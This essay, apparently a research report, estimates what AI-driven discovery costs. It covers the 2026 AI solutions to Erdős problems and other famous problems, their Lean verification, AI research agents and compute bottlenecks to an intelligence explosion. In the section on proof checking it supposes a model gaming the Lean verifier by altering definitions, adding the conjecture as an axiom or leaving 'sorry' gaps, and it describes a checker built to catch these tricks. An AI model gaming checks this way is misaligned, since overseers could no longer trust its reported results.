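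A lab with little computation therefore benefits much less from these methods than a frontier lab, which supports Chopra's argument. But inventing a method can take far less computation than getting the most from it. The largest model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took three and a half days to train on eight GPUs.

### Leading and following

If matching a result costs much less than reaching it first, groups with smaller budgets should be able to catch up quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in late 2025 that the average gap was about three months. Patel more recently put the gap at four months. Gundlach and colleagues found that open models offered the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models held most of the top scores.

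An average lag can hide large differences between tasks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists an October 2026 version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, at 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3 that month, about 40 days after Astra's first results. Developing a frontier model takes much longer than 40 days, so Google had probably done much of the work before Astra appeared. A short lag between two rich labs therefore looks more like independent discovery than low-cost copying.

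The lag also measures time rather than cost, since a follower can catch up in four months by spending as much as the leader did. Measuring how much less the follower spent would require its full budget, including failed training runs and any data taken from the leader's model.

### Possibility, copying and method

Part of the saving may come from knowing that a result is possible, but this helps only if a lab might otherwise have given up or spent its money on a problem with no solution. Suppose a lab has ten approaches to a problem and knows that exactly one will work. It will try 5.5 of them on average. If a rival announces a success without describing the method, that average doesn't change. Learning which approach worked reduces it to one.

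ELF OpenGo is a rough test of how much computation is saved by knowing that a result is possible and how it was reached. Facebook's researchers knew that a program could master Go through self-play, and they had DeepMind's published method, so they didn't have to work through the failed ideas that came before it. Their training still took 74 GPU-years. Better methods account for KataGo's later fiftyfold reduction in computation, and for most of the reduction in architecture search, where each group had read the earlier papers and could build on them.

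For language models, nobody has measured how much of the fall in cost comes from better methods and how much comes from copying stronger models. The threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues call algorithmic includes both, and so does Scher's much larger estimate. The difference between Scher's figure and Ho's doesn't isolate the effect of copying, because the two also cover different years, kinds of training and tests. Researchers could measure that effect directly by training two models with the same method and computation, and giving only one of them a stronger model's answers.

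Copying also moves part of the cost onto somebody else. If a lab spends $100 million on a model and a follower spends $1 million training a smaller one on the first model's answers, the follower's result looks 100 times cheaper, but the two together have spent $101 million. If 100 followers do the same and share the original cost equally, each result costs $2 million.

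## What the open mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026 cost

AI systems solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in 2026. These results are better evidence about discovery than benchmark scores, because nobody knew the answers in advance. Some are reported with a price, but it usually covers only the successful attempts. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in a lecture that year that people announce successes and not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computation they used. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, quotes his lecture and describes an experiment that reports both.

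### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the 20th century, left behind more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online catalogue of them, chose 68 still open in August 2026 that he considered among the most interesting and difficult. He thought a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

Five AI models then made one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They worked without human help or internet access and had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Disproving problem 74 cost $218, and proving problem 126 cost $247. Problem 74 is about how many colours a network needs if two are nearly enough for every small part of it, and problem 126 is about the prime factors of sums.

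Astra solved three more problems in later attempts with larger budgets and varied settings. The cost of a solution depends heavily on which attempts are included in it.

| Attempts included | Total cost | Problems solved | Cost per solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two successes in the first run | $465 | 2 | $233 |
| The first run, if every attempt had stopped at $300 | at most $20,400 | 2 | at most $10,200 |
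| The first run at Astra's real prices | about $37,000 | 3 | about $12,000 |
| All of Astra's attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

The second and third rows differ because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices. The software enforcing the limit used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high, so most of the failed attempts cost between $545 and $572. The extra money let Astra disprove problem 1 for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom leave that result out of the official score because it cost more than $300.

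Astra's 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the $220,000 went to failed attempts. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems, and all of them failed. If each of those attempts had the same chance of succeeding, that chance was probably below 1.7%, so a solution would take at least 58 attempts on average.

The later solutions also cost more than the early ones. The first run produced three for about $37,000, and the remaining $183,000 or so produced two more, at over $90,000 each. This fits the steep cost reading and the pattern Schaeffer and colleagues found in repeated sampling, where a few very hard problems use up most of the attempts. But five solutions are too few to fit a curve, and Adamczewski and Bloom didn't plan the extra attempts as a systematic test of larger budgets.

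### Better models and bigger budgets

The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none of the problems under the same $300 limit. Their 272 attempts cost about $81,600 in total. The difference between two solutions and none could be luck, since a model that solves 3% of such problems would still fail on all 68 about one time in eight.

Astra's repeated successes make luck a much less likely explanation. It solved problem 74 in six out of six attempts and problem 126 in four out of four, at no more than $271 per attempt. The other models failed all eight of their attempts at the same two problems, even though Sol could use about twice as many tokens as Astra for the same money. On these two problems, using a better model therefore helped more than doubling the tokens.

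This doesn't show that the older models could never have solved them. If each $300 attempt gave Sol one chance in 100 of solving problem 74, it would have needed about $30,000 on average, or $300 million if the chance was one in a million. One failed attempt isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

The same may be true of the problems on which Astra failed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, including many that a newer OpenAI model solved that month. A lab seeking more solutions might have done better to wait for a newer model than to keep paying for attempts by the old one. But someone has to pay to train the newer model, so cheap solutions are compatible with enormous spending on training, as the race reading predicts.

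### How a computer checks a proof

A small program called the *kernel* checks each step of a Lean proof against a fixed set of logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. If the kernel accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a person, a language model or a blind search.

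But the kernel can't check whether a proof is of the right theorem. A model could change a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or add the conjecture as an axiom. It could also leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", which lets an unfinished proof compile. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore used a program called Comparator, which starts from a trusted copy of the conjecture and accepts a proof only if it ends in exactly that statement and uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Comparator also reruns the whole proof through the kernel in a place the model can't reach. This largely avoids the contamination trap, provided somebody has translated the conjecture into Lean correctly.

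Writing a proof in Lean can take more work than finding it. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines were needed because the proof relies on a deep theorem that Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, didn't yet contain. A model in the $300 test may have found a correct argument but used up its budget while translating it into Lean, so the test probably overstates the cost of finding a proof.

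Checking written proofs takes a lot of expert labour. In the second round of First Proof, a test built on problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees reading each one.

### Ten results for $2,000

On 1 August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. The results included a bound on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a proof that a certain kind of infinite group exists. The ten results cost $2,000 in total, or about $200 each on average, because OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* refers to the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems". Scientific American also gave $2,000 as the total, but Willison (2026) took it as the cost of each result.

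OpenAI calculated this cost at Sol's prices. At Astra's later prices, it would be roughly $4,000. Neither figure includes the cost of preparing the manuscripts or translating the proofs into Lean, which OpenAI did afterwards.

The $2,000 doesn't cover problems that Astra failed to solve, either. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent much on each. He didn't say how many. If Astra had succeeded as rarely as in the official $300 test, OpenAI would have had to try about 340 problems to solve ten. At $200 each, that would be $68,000, or $6,800 per result.

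Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then gave the ten problems to Claude Fable and reported that it solved five within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. The critic Gary Marcus took this as a sign that Astra was less of an advance than it seemed, and complained that OpenAI hadn't run a control group. His criticism of the claim about Astra is fair. Fable's result also shows that choosing the problems can be a large part of the work, since anyone who knows which ten of the 340 are within reach can skip 97% of the attempts.

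In March, GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first AI solution to a problem in another Epoch AI collection. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could then solve the same problem at least some of the time.

### Four thousand problems in October

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a newer model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to thezvi, OpenAI had asked the model to solve about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single standard prompt, and each solution took three hours of computation on average. One result lowered the exponent in the best known bound on the work needed to multiply large matrices from about 2.37 to 2.25. Another proved the unique games conjecture, a central open question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had Lean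 proofs.

If each family answers one of the problems, the model solved about 9% of them. The three-hour average covers only the solutions. If the failures also averaged three hours, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per family.

The model isn't on sale, so its hours are hard to convert into dollars. In the Erdős tests, Astra's successful attempts cost about $16 per hour of working time. At that rate, three hours would cost about $48, and the whole project about $190,000, or some $520 per family. If the newer model cost ten times as much per hour, the cost per family would be about $5,200. Failed attempts may also have run much longer than three hours, since a model that doesn't find a proof has no natural stopping point. By these rough guesses, including the failures could raise the cost of a solution at least tenfold.

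### The most famous results

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where a function closely connected to the prime numbers equals zero. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If he was right, the number of primes up to any size is always close to its expected value.

In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a related result. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, Claude raised a known lower bound on the share of the zeros that lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. It explored 650 unsuccessful ideas before using about 60 subagents, and generated 31 million output tokens. At $50 per million, those tokens would cost about $1,550, not counting the text the model read.

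On 20 November, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

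Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computation he used, according to Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). The essay infers the claim in its title from the computing resources of Alpöge's employer, though the claim may well be right. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, so the work took about six weeks.

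The length of the code gives a rough minimum cost. At ten tokens a line, writing 17 million lines once takes 170 million tokens, or about $8,500 at $50 per million. This estimate leaves out the search for ideas and discarded drafts, but an ordinary program may have generated some of the lines, which would lower it. The real cost could be tens of thousands of dollars or many millions.

The cost of solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, is also unconfirmed. OpenAI announced its solution on 8 September, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI put all of it into Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof.

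| Date in 2026 | Result | Reported cost | Attempts and successes | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture | No confirmed figure | One success, failures unknown | Epoch AI |
| 1 August | Ten results by Astra | About $2,000 in total | Ten successes, failures unknown | OpenAI |
| August | Zeros of the zeta function | 31 million output tokens | 650 failed ideas, one result | Channel Insider |
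| 1 September | Erdős problems, first run | At most $20,400 under the cap | 68 attempts, two official successes | Adamczewski and Bloom |
| 1 September | Erdős problems, all of Astra's attempts | Over $220,000 | Five of 68 problems | Adamczewski and Bloom |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem | No confirmed figure | One success, failures unknown | Computational Complexity |
| 6 October | 372 families of results | About three hours of computation per solution | About 4,000 problems tried | thezvi |
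| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Undisclosed | One success, failures unknown | Grey Enlightenment |

### Training and earlier mathematics

These prices exclude the cost of training the model. If the October model had cost $1 billion to develop, and all of that were charged to its mathematics, each of the 372 families would cost another $2.7 million. If mathematics made up 1% of the model's use and were charged only that share, each family would cost about another $27,000.

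Discovering new knowledge doesn't always cost a lot if only the computation beyond training counts. Even $44,000 for an Erdős problem, including the cost of all the failures, is less than many mathematicians earn in a year. If a full share of the training cost is included, each discovery may cost millions of dollars.

The prices also leave out the human work that the models started from. The complexity theorist Henry Yuen had spent about two years of graduate school on one of the ten August problems, which asks how quickly the chance of winning a quantum game falls when players play many copies of it at once. He proved a weaker version in 2016, and he says Astra's proof starts where his paper stopped. He had given the problem to GPT-5.5 a month earlier, and it made little progress. His paper was available to both models, so earlier human work was not enough by itself.

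A human mathematician also steered the search for the Riemann proof. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account of the work. He had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. Claude then suggested the crucial construction, in an area of number theory that Alpöge hadn't mastered. The $200 subscription price doesn't include his years of training, which were part of the prior knowledge behind the search.

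### Making a proof intelligible

Checking the Riemann proof took far less computation than the six weeks of work that produced it. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that one independent checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. These times exclude compiling the 175,187 files.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge explains that he was joking when he mentioned a written version of 250,000 pages, a number many people took literally. He also concedes that the Lean code is "full of garbage".

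Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted a shorter version of the code on 25 November. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and proves exactly the same theorems. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. This is a familiar kind of discovery gap, because once the first proof existed, Sernau's group could look for a shorter one without wondering whether the method worked.

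A short program isn't an explanation, though. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI systems. The second draft is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements it doesn't prove, so some mathematicians think the main work still has to be done. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who says that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that this proof doesn't answer that question.

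Whether this work belongs in the cost of the discovery depends on what people wanted. Someone who only needs to know that the hypothesis is true can rely on the Lean proof now, but anyone who wants ideas to use on other problems has to wait for the explanation. Bloom has been doing similar work on the Erdős problems. The $405 doesn't include the hours he spent reinterpreting Astra's disproof of problem 1 in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

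### Is it refined brute force?

One could see these results as refined brute force, in which a model applies known techniques to thousands of problems, a verifier rejects the failures, and the successes come from the number of attempts. The 650 failed ideas and the $215,000 that Astra spent on failures seem to fit this view, as does Yuen's impression that Astra's proof used tricks that specialists in neighbouring fields probably already knew between them.

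But the searches were far too small to succeed by brute force without an excellent prior. Even if each of Claude's 31 million tokens had been a complete candidate, a blind search could have covered only about 25 yes-or-no choices, and a long proof involves far more. Astra also solved two of the Erdős problems every time it tried. Adamczewski and Bloom's early impression is that its six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. A model that depended on rare lucky guesses wouldn't keep solving the same problem in different ways.

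Chopra could reply that the search took place during training. The published prices exclude training, so they can't rule this out. They do show that the finished models needed little search on the problems they solved.

Brute force better describes how OpenAI found those problems in October. It could afford to try all 4,000, so nobody had to predict which ones AI could solve. More than 90% of the attempts may have failed, but each success was a new theorem. A mathematician can't use that strategy, because one person can work seriously on perhaps a few dozen problems in a career.

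### How typical are Erdős problems?

Erdős problems are popular tests for AI partly because they are easy to state, and many turned out to be easy to solve. Bloom has criticised their use as a benchmark, saying that many of the ones AI solved were obscure, had been forgotten by mathematicians until his website made them popular, and needed only slight changes to well-known techniques. Such problems had stayed unsolved mainly because few people had tried them. Low prices for solving them are therefore little evidence of what it costs to solve problems that resisted decades of work.

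An earlier experiment shows how much the choice of problems can affect the count. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in one Lean collection. It resolved nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these came from only seven problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants. They consider four of the seven unambiguously solved.

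Bloom chose his 68 problems to avoid these weaknesses, and most had already received a lot of attention, but they still reflect his tastes. Seven are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, so one new idea might solve several of them. The test also leaves out any problem that is hard to express with the definitions in Mathlib. OpenAI's results cover a wider range of fields, including quantum physics and the theory of computation, so the low prices aren't limited to Erdős problems. But OpenAI chose its own problems, and for the August results it published only the successes.

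People had also already posed all of these problems. Astra had to find its own intermediate steps, but Erdős had noticed that the questions were worth asking. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who describes his own research as a search for the simplest situation that people don't yet understand and treats solving problems as secondary. If much of mathematics advances this way, finding a proof accounts for only part of the cost of a discovery.

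## When every test needs an experiment or a training run

Checking a proof in Lean takes only a computer, so a model can discard hundreds of bad ideas for little more than the price of the tokens. But in most sciences, testing an idea means running an experiment or a long simulation. Making the thinking free would cut a project's total cost tenfold if thinking made up 90% of it and testing the rest, but by only 10% if those shares were reversed.

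### A catalyst inside a computer

*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how language-model agents carried out most of a study of copper-zinc alloys, from choosing a research plan to writing the manuscript. These alloys catalyze the production of methanol. The agents investigated whether molecules that stick to the metal during the reaction draw zinc atoms to the surface or drive them below it. They tested this mainly with density functional theory (DFT), a standard way to approximate how electrons behave in a material.

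The simulations took about 970 GPU-hours. Fei and colleagues estimate that the language models cost at most a few tens of dollars, and they conclude that simulation limits this kind of research far more than tokens do. The dollar figure is rough because they kept no central record of tokens. The calls they list, for audits, discussions, literature checks and writing, don't include the research agent's 13,679 tool uses. If each of those cost five cents, they would add about $680. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the simulations cost about $1,900, so they would still be the larger expense, but by a factor of about three instead of a hundred.

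Even 970 GPU-hours is very little compared with training a frontier model. If each GPU did 10 trillion operations a second, the simulations took about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is about 14 million times larger.

The agents also had a much faster test, a machine-learning model that approximates DFT. They ran it 171 times, and the results suggested that most of the molecules hardly affected the zinc. But in DFT, the molecules made zinc less likely to move to the surface in 14 of the 17 cases that passed the quality checks. The agents then stopped using the fast model as a substitute for DFT and used it only to decide which simulations to run first. As with drug screening, a fast test saves little if it poorly predicts the results of the slower one.

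Some mistakes took both reasoning and simulation to correct. The draft manuscript claimed that formate, one of the molecules, had opposite effects on two different faces of the crystal. An auditing agent noticed by reasoning alone that the two simulations also differed in how much formate covered the surface. Finding the right answer required new simulations with matching coverage, which showed that formate drew zinc to both faces when coverage was low.

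Chemists who worked with the team estimated that an experienced PhD researcher would have needed one to two months for the study. The agents took about two weeks, including about five days of DFT simulations. Even if the agents had thought instantly, the project would have been less than three times as fast on the same GPUs. This is only one project, and people intervened 16 times. It also used simplified models of the alloy, and a real catalyst might behave differently.

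### Kosmos and its datasets

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) tests how much more an AI system discovers when it works for longer. A scientist gives the system, also called Kosmos, a dataset and a goal. In each cycle, it runs up to ten data analyses and literature searches, then uses the results to choose the next ones. A run lasts up to 12 hours and, on average, executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

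Academic groups collaborating on the project judged the findings after 5, 10 and 20 cycles, and reported that the number of valuable findings grew linearly with the number of cycles. They also estimated that the work of a 20-cycle run would have taken them about six months, roughly twice as long as the work of the first five cycles. The average cycle over the full run therefore produced about half as many months' worth of work as the average cycle in the first five. Both the number of findings and the months of work could still have grown linearly if the first few cycles were unusually productive.

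The groups had supplied the research problems and judged a system they had helped test, so their counts are weaker evidence than an independent assessment would be. In one 35-cycle project, the researchers went back to the findings from cycle 8 because those findings formed a more coherent account.

Separate evaluators checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis but only 57.9% for interpretations that combined several sources. A typical discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims, so at the average accuracy about five of them would be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues write that experts need a lot of time to find the valuable discoveries, and that no automated method can reliably do it.

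Kosmos doesn't run experiments, and its reported effort doesn't include the work of producing the data. One dataset came from the brains of 17 mice. Researchers had injected a virus into each mouse's brain, waited at least three weeks, and then, in some of the mice, switched on neurons that lower body temperature. Kosmos correctly concluded that the cooled brains were recycling more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then tried to rule out that they were making more nucleotides from scratch, but the data contained only the amounts present at one moment, not the rates at which they were changing. Getting those rates would have required another experiment, however many more cycles Kosmos ran.

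### Two places on the instrument

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) asks what would limit science if AI could do nearly all the work that people now do at a computer. He argues that ideas and analyses would become abundant, while measurements, well-supported conclusions and people with the authority to act on them would remain scarce, a change he calls the scarcity inversion.

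His main example is a hypothetical search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. Agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to reduce them to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make but has instrument time to test only two. If the agents proposed a million compositions, the laboratory would still test only two. Those two might be better candidates, but only if the simulations were accurate enough to pick them out.

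Fields that don't need instruments can move much faster. DeBardeleben cites a public table of the largest known networks in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a limited number of steps of each other. Between January and 7 October 2026, contributors replaced records 192 times, across 80 of the table's 126 entries. He cautions that the history of earlier changes is incomplete and that the table isn't proof that AI caused the increase in new records.

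One objection to DeBardeleben's argument is that good reasoning also makes it easier to choose experiments and interpret their results. He grants this but replies that a model can't use a measurement that nobody has made. Both points seem right. If one experiment in 60 succeeds, a laboratory needs an average of 60 experiments to get a success. Better reasoning might raise the success rate to one in six and reduce that average to six, but the laboratory would still have to run at least one experiment. DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which stands to gain if rare instruments become more important, though his reply doesn't depend on that.

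The disagreement is about how far thinking can replace experiments. Economists have a measure for this and have tried to estimate it for AI research.

### When researchers can replace experiments

AI research takes place entirely inside computers, but testing a new training method usually means training a model. Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research and then improve themselves faster and faster, which they call an intelligence explosion. That forecast depends heavily on how large the test models have to be. If finding good ideas takes huge experiments, a lab with a fixed number of chips couldn't keep up that pace, however many AI systems it had doing research.

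Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research with a production function. Its inputs are research compute *K*, which is used for experiments, and labour *L*, which may come from people or AI systems. Effective research effort is

F = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight given to compute, and σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input replaces the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that wants the same output at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to labour by about σ%. When σ = 0, the lab doesn't change the ratio, because every experiment needs a fixed amount of labour. When σ = 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ).

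Suppose a lab starts with one unit of labour and one unit of research compute, the two have equal weight, and its effective effort is 1. AI then multiplies the labour while the compute stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
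| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is below 1, extra labour soon stops helping because the lab runs out of experiments for it to work on. If it is above 1, careful planning and analysis can keep making up for a shortage of compute.

Whether an explosion follows also depends on how hard new ideas are to find. In the model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to *A*^φ × F^λ, where *A* is their current quality. A higher φ means past progress helps more with the next improvement, and a λ below 1 means researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Better algorithms also let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips.

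If σ is above 1, algorithms improve explosively when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ equals 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if φ alone exceeds 1. But a fixed staff of human researchers would then be enough to cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

For example, suppose φ is 0.5, λ is 0.7 and γ is 0.5. If σ is above 1, the sum is 1.2 and progress explodes. If σ equals 1, the sum is 0.85 and progress slows down, even though ideas are equally hard to find in both cases.

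### Opposite answers from the same labs

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs used much more of it per employee. From this they estimated σ at 2.58, which means labour and compute can easily replace each other.

They then changed one assumption, making the useful input the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models instead of total research compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

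A simplified example shows how the same records can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while a lab's staff and wages stay the same. The lab's largest models now take 100 times as much compute to train, and its research also uses 100 times as much. In the first version, the price of compute fell tenfold and the lab bought 100 times as much, so σ is 2. In the second, a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much, because it needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price. The lab still runs the same number of experiments with the same staff, so σ is 0.

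Which version is better depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. If a lab can always learn what it needs from a model of some fixed size, it can run more experiments each year as chips get cheaper. If it needs a model at least a thousandth the size of its best one, each experiment gets more expensive whenever the best model grows faster than chips get cheaper.

The data can't settle this because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-sized experiments constant, as in the example, and probably accounts for much of the near-zero estimate. They warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

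The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in all these checks, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that decides whether an explosion is plausible, though it is too close to 1 to be sure the true value is below it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven others, calls their findings inconclusive.

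### Two GPUs, eight GPUs and nine-tenths of a budget

Two of the most influential results in modern AI used little hardware. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that convinced many researchers to take up deep learning, in five or six days on two gaming GPUs. The first transformer paper estimated that training its model on eight GPUs took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about one 20-millionth of the estimate for Grok 4.

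Sutskever used both examples in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said research needs some compute, but it was far from obvious that it needs the largest amount ever used. He granted that more compute helps a company that wants to build the very best system. Sutskever had by then founded Safe Superintelligence, which had much less compute than the largest labs, so he had a reason to hold this view.

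The transformer is the better example of the two, because AlexNet's success was partly a discovery about the value of more computation. AlexNet used a type of design from the 1980s but was very large for its time. Its creators filled the memory of both GPUs and expected faster chips and more data to improve the results.

By contrast, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training of released models, and the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Cunningham and colleagues report similar estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. By Epoch AI's estimate, this other work took nine times as much compute as the final runs, which is 27 times the ratio that Whitfill and Wu assumed. The two ratios may be based on different definitions of research.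 A constant error in the assumed ratio wouldn't change Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ, but a change in the true ratio over the years would.

The 90% figure doesn't show how large the experiments were. Nine full-sized runs use as much compute as 9,000 runs at a thousandth of the size. The figure also reflects what OpenAI chose to spend, and a lab that can get compute more cheaply than good researchers will run experiments that a poorer lab would replace with more careful thought.

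AI agents now add to the labour at these labs. According to OpenAI's own measurements, cited by DeBardeleben, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day by mid-August 2026. Researchers who ran experiments were also running a record number each, on average, though the company had more compute too. If agents mainly help people run more experiments, they increase the demand for compute instead of replacing it.

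### Can a small run identify a good idea?

In *Discovered, Not Designed*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared searches that use small experiments with searches that use only full ones. They asked GPT-5.5 to improve the design and training of a small language model with 185 million parameters. A complete search took thousands of GPU-hours.

In the direct method, every proposed change went straight into a full training run. There was only enough compute for 14 attempts in each of five parallel searches, 70 in total. In the other method, GPT-5.5 tried its changes on 2% or 5% of the training data, and each of the five searches had access to the changes that had worked in the others. A promising change got a full run only if it helped on at least two of the other four small sets and then on two sets with about 10% of the data.

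| Method | Attempts per search | Full training runs | Runs that raised accuracy by at least 1% | Best gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every change trained in full | 14 | 70 | 0 | 0.92% |
| Small runs first | 100 | 39 | 13 | 2.48% |

Both methods used the same total GPU compute, and the gains are relative to the original model's accuracy. Small runs helped by rejecting bad changes early and by giving GPT-5.5 many more chances to learn from its results, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. For a model that handles both images and text, 57 of 61 full runs succeeded when small runs came first, compared with 12 of 100 without them.

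Small runs still did not reliably predict whether an individual idea would work at larger scale. Two-thirds of the language-model changes that had passed every smaller test missed the 1% target in the full run. In a separate test on video recommendation systems, one design improved results by 10.66% on a small dataset but made them 0.79% worse on a larger one.

The full runs were also small by the standards of frontier labs, whose models are thousands of times larger. The successful changes were mostly adaptations of known techniques, such as averaging several saved versions of a model from late in its training. Peng and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that low-compute tests reduce total compute when researchers refine a small model, but little evidence about whether anyone could use such tests to recognise an advance as important as the transformer.

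A rough calculation shows how much compute an imperfect small test can save. Suppose a lab has 1,000 ideas, of which ten work at full scale, and a small run takes a thousandth of the compute of a full one. If 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones pass the small run, about 58 ideas go on to full runs and eight succeed. Including the small runs, the lab uses the equivalent of about seven full runs per success, compared with 100 if it tested every idea at full scale.

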